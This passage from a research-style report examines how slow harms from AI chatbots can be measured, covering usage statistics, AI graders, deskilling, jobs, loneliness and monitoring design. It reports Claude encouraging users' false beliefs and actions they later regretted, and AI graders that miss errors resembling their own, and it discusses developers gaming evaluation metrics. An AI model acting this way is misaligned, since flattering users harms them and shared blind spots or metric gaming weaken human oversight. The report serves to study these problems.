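Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the figures considerably. A detector that finds most real cases also produces false alarms. Suppose that 0.05% of conversations really show signs of psychosis, and that software detects 90% of those conversations but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 0.145% of all conversations, nearly three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. If engineers then halved the false alarms, the reported share would drop to about 0.095% even though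 the users had not changed. For a similar reason, OpenAI cautioned that its future figures might not be comparable with these.

The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT affected anyone's health. They cover a single period, with no earlier baseline or comparison group, and people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. OpenAI gave no separate rate for depression. It acknowledged that symptoms of depression are relatively common, but said its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. That priority makes sense for preventing emergencies, but a small rise in ordinary depression would not appear in any of the three rates.

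OpenAI did measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies, and estimated that a recent update had made replies that fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less common in these areas. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed on whether a reply was undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Anthropic's largest study of this kind looked for subtler problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. They regard people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A chat seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the study mainly measured whether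 a conversation had the potential to disempower the user:

| Type of potential | What could happen | Example the study rates as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value-judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to Claude | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

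A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and severe potential for the other two types was rarer. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

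The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. A single average would have hidden where the problem was concentrated, as with the winter ozone loss.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that appeared to conflict with their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say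 so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. They would be unlikely to file an incident report, so usage data may be one of the few ways to find them.

The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human reviewer's. On a four-level scale, this is a lenient test, because a model could rate every moderate conversation as mild and still pass. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their rates show broad patterns rather than precise measurements.

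### A rise that nobody can explain

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. They graded every month with the same system, so a change of grader cannot explain the rise.

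The researchers could not identify the cause of the increase. It roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but built up over several months. Conversations on personal subjects became more common, which explains part of the increase, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or the people who gave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to rate technical conversations, so personal ones could become a larger share of the sample.

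Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. If people enjoy being misled, their approval is a poor measure of harm. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the result supports OpenAI's explanation of its failed update with data from another company's chatbot.

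Anthropic also uses a preference model, software that scores replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether it would reduce disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

The companies deserve credit for this work. OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its own testers, and Anthropic published evidence that a problem with its product might be growing and that users liked the conversations in which it appeared. Outsiders would have struggled to obtain either result. If volunteers donated 10,000 Claude conversations to a university, only about eight would likely show severe potential for reality distortion, too few to compare across subjects or track over time.

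AI companies choose what to measure and what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues write that these companies face competitive pressure to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public. Outsiders can read the studies a company has released, but they cannot tell how many others it ran or what those found.

### What usage data leave out

Clio analyses conversations, so it cannot show what people do afterwards. A company might see that someone sounded sad in March. If that person then stopped using the chatbot and became depressed in September, the company's records would show only that a customer had left.

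Other information is missing because of privacy protections or the company's choice of data. In Anthropic's case, these gaps remove much of what a search for diffuse and delayed harm would need:

| What Anthropic's research lacks | What a monitor loses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations beyond a limited period | A long baseline like the one from Halley |
| The same users' conversations over time | A way to see delayed effects |
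| Users' locations | A comparison between places with heavy and light use |
| Business customers' conversations | Evidence about people affected by an employer's or insurer's AI |

The first three gaps protect users, and closing them would carry risks. If a company kept every conversation for ten years, with names and locations, the record would be very useful to epidemiologists but would put users at risk.

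A/B tests can separate the effects of a new chatbot version from differences between its users, which ordinary usage data cannot do. Because the company assigns versions at random, people who live alone or are already prone to depression should be equally common in both groups. A difference between the groups is then good evidence that the new version caused it. But the usual test compares two versions of a chatbot. If both versions raised the risk of depression from 20 to 21 in 1,000, the test would show no difference. Detecting that increase would require a third group that used no chatbot, and a company cannot easily stop people from using a rival's.

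A test that decides whether to release an update must also end before the release, so it cannot detect harm that takes a year to appear. Even an immediate effect could be too small to detect. Suppose the new version alone caused the rise from 20 to 21 in 1,000, starting on the first day. A year-long test would need about 315,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. In a two-week test, only about one twenty-sixth as many people would become depressed, so each group would need more than 8 million. The company would also have to find out who had become depressed, which ratings and usage patterns do not reveal.

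Effects on other people are even harder to measure this way. Someone who receives a break-up message that Claude wrote is in neither test group. If AI-written applications flooded employers and made it harder for everyone to get an interview, users of both versions would suffer equally, so comparing them would not reveal the harm.

### When AI graders make the same mistakes

Companies cannot pay people to read millions of chats, so they use AI models to grade them. This works well if the grader detects the chatbot's mistakes, but a grader with similar training to the chatbot may miss some of them.

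Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If they actually matched on 91%, $k$ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for whether the models gave the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

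They then asked nine models to grade other models' answers to difficult questions without giving them an answer key. Every grader tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. More accurate models also got higher marks, but the effect of similarity remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

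Using several graders helps less than it might seem. If $m$ graders are about equally good and the average correlation between their errors is $r$, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI graders had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate recent models, including models from different companies. Even a different type of AI may not be an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two specialised decision models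 shared many of the errors of general language models, though two examples are too few to say whether this is true of all such models.

In Anthropic's disempowerment study, one Claude model graded conversations with other Claude models. If Claude models tend to see excessive agreement as kindness, the grader would miss some of the harm, and comparing its grades with those of human reviewers would reveal this only if the reviewers were stricter. Claude could also overstate harm. Anthropic warns in the study's appendix that Claude, when asked to describe problems, tends to find one even if it is trivial, and may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The company therefore advises against using Clio's groups to estimate how common a harm is.

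*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure the graders' shared errors. The ozone network in effect did this with Dobson instrument No. 83, its international standard. For chatbots, people would have to supply the trusted answers, and OpenAI's clinicians disagreed roughly a quarter of the time.

### A very large sample can still be wrong

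A study of more than a million conversations has a tiny margin of error, but that margin doesn't include error from differences between the sample and the people a researcher wants to know about.

US surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic showed how serious this can be. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared survey estimates of the share of adults with a first vaccine dose with official figures. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, put the share at 70% by the end of May 2021, when the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses overestimated the share by 14 percentage points.

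Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician who worked on the study, had named this problem the big data paradox in 2018. The error of a sample average is the product of three factors:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

- $\rho$ is the correlation between whether people are in the sample and the quantity being measured. In a random sample it is close to zero.
- $N$ is the size of the population and $n$ is the size of the sample.
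- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, here about 0.5.

With roughly 250 million US adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so an error of 0.17 requires a correlation of only about 0.01. By the same figures, vaccinated people were about twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people, but the correlation is small because only about one adult in 1,000 answered. The usual margin of error for 250,000 responses would have been about 0.2 percentage points, but the survey was about as accurate as a random sample of nine people would typically have been.

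A larger survey was also less accurate than a smaller one in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey that typically had 25,000 responses with one that had 2,700. The average error was 37% for the larger survey and 14% for the smaller one.

Companies can still learn some things from usage data. Anthropic drew its 1.5 million conversations at random from its consumer service, so they should represent that service well for the week they cover. They are much weaker evidence about people who use other chatbots, and they provide no evidence about people who don't use chatbots.

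The sample behind the rising trend is more doubtful, because users chose which conversations to rate. Suppose that 2% of all conversations involve a personal crisis, and that users are at first equally likely to rate any conversation. Crises would then make up 2% of the rated sample. If people in crisis later became twice as likely to leave a rating, that share would rise to 3.9%, even if crises were no more common. A sample of half a million conversations would still show this false increase, because a large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for who chooses to rate.

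## What have outside measurements found about AI's slow effects so far?

An AI company's usage data don't show what happens after a conversation ends, so outside researchers have looked for AI's effects in other records. The most useful were already being kept before AI arrived, such as clinics' records of procedures, employers' payrolls and old posts on websites. Nobody kept comparable records of how attached people feel to software, so researchers have studied that mainly through experiments.

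### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who came to rely on it might look less carefully when it was off. Some patients would then develop cancer years later, and none of them could know whether a more attentive doctor would have found the growth.

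*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs that doctors at four Polish clinics had lost skill after working with AI. The clinics had introduced AI software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, using the clinics' written reports for the earlier procedures.

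Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The main rival explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the drop, but more than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the examination. Busier doctors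 may also have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

The colonoscopies with AI are harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 22.4% of those without AI in the same months and 28.4% before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group had also been using it and had become worse at finding adenomas without it. If they are right, doctors who have used AI can make a misleading comparison group even when the software is switched off. But both later rates would also be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

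The study does not show that patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063). In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when software takes over one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills lapse. The Polish team replied that it had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

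Two larger studies have found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of colonoscopies in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Among experienced doctors the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the confidence interval for that group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

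Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian clinics had removed it, so the loss may last only as long as doctors keep using AI. A Japanese study counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it at a hospital where doctors did both kinds throughout, and the unaided rate did not decline. But the study ran for three years, long enough that improvement with practice could have hidden a loss. Okumura's team accepts in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much in method to settle the matter.

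*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. This is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a reason to run better trials.

### Are there fewer jobs for young workers?

The evidence on jobs covers far more people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that were in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They use published ratings to sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

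Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the totals don't show it. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There is no such gap among older workers.

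The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Applicants who get no reply seldom know whether AI was a factor, so neither incident reports nor company usage data would have revealed this pattern.

The comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect if something else hit the more exposed occupations harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three other possible causes. The table gives employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, with one standard error.

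| Adjustment | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −19.3 ± 3.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.4 ± 3.8 |
| Working from home | −18.5 ± 4.7 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −5.9 ± 7.5 |
| All three | −5.1 ± 7.5 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes little, although they were a credible explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for education removes most of the difference but also more than doubles the standard error, because exposed occupations tend to require a degree, which leaves few similar occupations to compare them with. The education-adjusted result is compatible with both no effect and the original 19 points.

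This has two possible explanations. Something other than AI may have weakened demand for young graduates, in which case the decline is being wrongly attributed to AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which is right, but they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

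The study's best evidence for AI's involvement comes from combining payroll data with Anthropic's published usage data. Employment fell for young workers mainly in occupations where people often hand whole tasks to Claude, and this association weakened steadily with age. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. Interest rates seem unlikely to produce that pattern.

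The critics' main argument is about timing. *Looking for the Ladder*, by the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, shows that job vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. It adds that only about 12% of large businesses were using AI to produce goods or services by the third quarter of 2025. Surveys of workers find that close to half use AI, so the level of exposure is also in dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the trends had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They reply that exposed young workers had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

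In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) provides an independent measurement, using US government records that link workers to employers, so the results don't depend on which firms buy ADP's services. Tucker reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, again mainly because of reduced hiring. Up to a quarter of the relative decline might be due to monetary policy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson's team works, notes that after adjustment some of Tucker's trends may also predate ChatGPT. It also mentions a study by Johnston and Makridis that links AI exposure to rising employment across whole sectors in data through 2024. Both findings can be true, since a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

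The newest study found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates in summer 2026, either against the previous four years or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the official US household survey for June to August 2026. They compared summers only with summers because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The conclusion held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

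Fairlie and Wu measured something different from the payroll studies, since they count a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop as employed. Their baseline consists mostly of summers after ChatGPT's release, so it would already include part of any effect that had been building since 2023. Household surveys are also too small to detect modest changes in a narrow age group. Still, the result shows that the worst predictions for the class of 2026 had not come true by August.

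The size of the payroll gap remains uncertain. ADP's clients include more large firms and more AI-exposed occupations than the US economy as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the researchers' update, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The researchers also changed their method between versions. The first version, in August 2025, led with an estimate of 13% that adjusted for conditions at each firm, while the current one leads with a simpler estimate of 19%. Comparing these figures would exaggerate the gap's growth. On the simpler measure, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks the gap continuously.

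### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

Payrolls and clinic reports don't show how people feel about a chatbot, so MIT and OpenAI ran a trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires at the start measured participants' baseline loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

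The conditions participants were assigned to had modest and mixed effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence on the chatbot compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The most widely reported finding was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social at the end of the trial.

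Participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so that finding may well reflect people talking more because they are becoming lonely. Every participant also used ChatGPT, so the trial, like a company's A/B test, could compare kinds of chatbot but could not show whether using one is worse than using none.

Trials with a comparison group have found short-term benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues) found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to a therapy chatbot and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms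 of depression had improved more in the chatbot group. Clinicians designed and supervised that product, so the result is only weak evidence of how a general chatbot affects someone who uses it alone.

All these trials were far too small and short to find the harm in the depression example. They can measure changes in mood, but not a slight rise in the number of people who become ill. An average could also hide harm to a few users who were already isolated if the chatbot comforted most of the others.

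### Are ideas and writing becoming more alike?

If millions of people consult the same few models, their work could become more alike even while each person's work improves. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, and the weaker writers gained most. But those stories resembled one another more closely, which no writer could have noticed from their own story alone.

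AI may make people's ideas more alike even after they stop using it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT. When those students lost access to it, their creative performance returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike, even 30 days later. The study was small, so the result needs repeating. In contrast, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing many AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied, though no better. That experiment showed more than 800 people examples of earlier ideas, some from AI. How people use AI seems to matter, and a laboratory task cannot show which kind of use is most common in everyday life.

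For writing outside the laboratory, the best measurements concern how far AI text has spread. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from epidemiology. To estimate deaths from a pandemic, researchers subtract the deaths they would have expected in an ordinary year from the number that occurred. Kobak and colleagues did this with words in more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. For each word they calculated

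$$\delta = p - q$$

where $p$ is the share of abstracts in 2024 that contained the word, and $q$ is the share they expected from the trend before ChatGPT. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. The pandemic had also produced a burst of new vocabulary, but those were mostly nouns for new subject matter. The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives, which suggests that the style of writing had changed.

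The method also gives a minimum for how many abstracts AI had altered. Suppose 10% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a list of words AI overuses, but 20% do. AI must then have altered at least 10% of all abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. With the best list they could find, Kobak and colleagues put the minimum at 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, and around 40% in some groups of papers.

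The measure doesn't require a detector that judges individual texts, and old abstracts give it a stable baseline. But the link between a word's frequency and AI use can change over time. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people began to point it out as a sign of ChatGPT, while less conspicuous words that ChatGPT often uses, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. An analyst who tracked only "delve" would have wrongly concluded that scientists were using AI less.

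The excess words measure exposure to AI, but don't by themselves show harm. AI may have helped a researcher who writes in a second language produce a clearer abstract, for example. To show that AI had harmed science by making it more uniform, someone would have to compare the content of papers and then show that the lost variety mattered.

### Are people contributing less to shared knowledge?

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the answers remained available to everyone. A chatbot answers one person in private. Stack Overflow publishes its old posts, so researchers had a complete baseline going back to 2008 without needing permission.

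*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The comparison sites were similar Russian and Chinese platforms, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at. Questions on Stack Overflow had already been declining for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated ChatGPT's effect. The researchers regard the 25% figure as a minimum, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. The war in Ukraine could also have affected activity on the Russian site, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because several different comparison groups gave similar results.

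Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in programmers' communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. The mathematics forums are no longer a usable comparison group because AI has become very good at mathematics, so an analyst starting today would find it much harder to isolate AI's effect.

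Wikipedia had such a decline, which bot traffic initially hid. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that visits by people were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation saw this only after it improved its software for recognising bots, because it had been counting some visits by programs built to evade detection as human. Miller attributed the drop to search engines that answer questions directly, often with AI, and to younger people's preference for social video, but he did not estimate how much was due to each.

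Whether any of this is harmful depends on its later effects. People who get a quick answer from a chatbot are better off that day, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear drop in the quality of the remaining posts. The worry is that fewer people will write down solutions to new problems, leaving later readers and later AI models with less to learn from. Nobody has yet measured whether this delayed loss is happening.

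### How long each effect took to find

Researchers detected the fall in Stack Overflow activity soonest, and released a first version of their study about eight months after ChatGPT launched. The change was large and abrupt, and anyone could download the data. Clinics held the Polish colonoscopy records privately, and more than three years passed between the last procedure and the study's publication. The delays in the table run from the AI system's arrival to the first public report.

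| Effect | Who held the data | Delay | Change, cause or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill in colonoscopy | Four Polish clinics | 3 years 9 months | A change in one study, but not in two others; cause disputed; no harm shown |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | ADP; US government | 2 years 9 months | A change in two sets of records; AI a plausible partial cause; lost openings, but no rise in graduate unemployment |
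| Emotional reliance | MIT and OpenAI | No change yet measured in the population | Small effects of chatbot type; no proof that heavy use causes loneliness |
| Sameness of ideas | Experimenters | No change yet measured in the population | A cause in most of these experiments; no harm shown |
| AI-influenced words in abstracts | Public archive | 1 year 7 months | A change that AI almost certainly caused; no evidence on harm |
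| Fewer public questions and answers | Public archive | 8 months | A change that AI very probably helped cause; harm not yet measured |

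## What monitoring design would catch them?

Researchers could measure the fall in Stack Overflow activity quickly because the site already had a public archive. Monitors could detect other slow effects nearly as fast only if someone had already begun keeping similar records. Ozone scientists, drug regulators and economists already use most of the necessary methods, but no organisation appears to have combined them to monitor AI.

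### What to arrange in advance

Monitoring should start with a baseline, because nobody can record one afterwards. Medical records, payrolls and death certificates already reach back well before 2022, so they can supply the baseline for any outcome they contain. They don't record AI use, so researchers have to measure that separately. It is too late to record how lonely adult chatbot users were before they started, but researchers could still do this for children who haven't started and for future users of products that few people own yet. Analysts should also commit to the baseline in writing, so that later updates don't make a slow harm look normal.

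A monitor needs at least two measurements with different likely errors. Three are better, because when two conflict it can be impossible to tell which is wrong, as happened to NASA's team in 1984. For depression, a monitor could compare doctors' diagnoses with questionnaires that people fill in themselves. If doctors screened more patients, diagnoses would rise but questionnaire scores would not. Economists studying entry-level jobs already work this way, using payroll data from one company and government records.

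A measurement can also lose its value because the company knows about it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI developers learn to do well on whatever evaluators measure. If a regulator tracked only the share of conversations that show distress, a company could lower that share by training its chatbot to change the subject. The company would have much more trouble influencing diagnoses. Gasser and his co-authors recommend using several measures that constrain one another, using evaluators with different incentives, and letting measures expire unless someone revalidates them.

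Monitoring software will always set some readings aside. Whoever runs it should keep those readings and publish the share set aside each month, so that outsiders can see a jump like the one in October 1983. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of conversations that Clio's minimum group size removes. A company should also keep a random sample of old conversations, from users who agree, so that it can compare each new classifier with the last.

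Analysts should break results down by age, sex, region and season before pooling them. Researchers studying AI meet this requirement more often than the others. The payroll study separated workers by age, and Anthropic's disempowerment study separated conversations by subject.

The results should then go into an open archive, even while they are provisional. An archive that accepted uncorrected values with a warning would have let NASA's team find the Halley readings. AI companies are a long way from sharing results like this. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed what model providers disclose after release. They found that providers collect some information about their models' effects but generally don't share it, even as totals.

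Finally, somebody has to be responsible for responding to an anomaly. Shanklin's letter to NASA reached someone who had no duty to pass it on. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that leading companies have set triggers for dangerous capabilities but have no explicit trigger or response plan for psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable groups after long use. He proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. An entry for diffuse harm could specify which official receives an alarm, how many days they have to reply and what data the company must then produce.

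### A comparison group when nearly everyone uses AI

If 95% of adults used AI regularly, the other 5% would be too unusual to show how the rest would have fared without it. Researchers would have to compare people who started at different times, use it to different degrees or use different versions. These differences are most useful when they come from chance or from an event unrelated to the outcome.

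A company can estimate a feature's effect by staggering its release. Suppose it releases a new companion feature to regions in random order over two years. Depression rises from 20.0 to 20.9 per 1,000 people in the regions that have the feature, and from 20.0 to 20.4 in those still waiting. Whatever caused the 0.4 rise in the waiting regions, perhaps a bad winter, probably had the same effect in the others. The remaining 0.5 per 1,000 is the estimated effect of the feature.

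Facebook did something similar without planning an experiment when it opened to US colleges in stages from 2004. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin later used the order to show that students' mental health got worse after Facebook reached their college. This comparison still works when a harm is delayed. If a release is staggered over two years and the harm takes three years to appear, the first regions will show it two years before the last ones. But a release staggered over a few weeks would leave too short a gap to measure.

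A long-term holdout group is a small, randomly chosen set of users who go without a new feature, or stay on an old version, for a year or more. It can reveal the combined effect of many small updates. Distinguishing a rate of 20 in 1,000 from 21 in 1,000 takes about 315,000 people in each group, which is under 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Detecting an effect a tenth that size would take a holdout a hundred times larger, or about 2.6% of users.

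People in the holdout can also switch to a rival product. If half of them did, and got the same feature there, the measured difference would halve and the company would need four times as many people to detect it. The company would also need a rule for ending the holdout early, in case the old version proved more dangerous. No AI company appears to have published health results from a holdout.

Outages and bans create natural experiments because they take AI away from people for reasons unrelated to their health. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Comparing Italy with its neighbours over those weeks could reveal quick effects, such as changes in how much code programmers wrote, but four weeks is far too short to measurably change a yearly illness rate. Stein and colleagues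 suggest that governments collect figures on how long AI services are down, to estimate the economic damage. Researchers could use the same figures to work out when these natural experiments took place.

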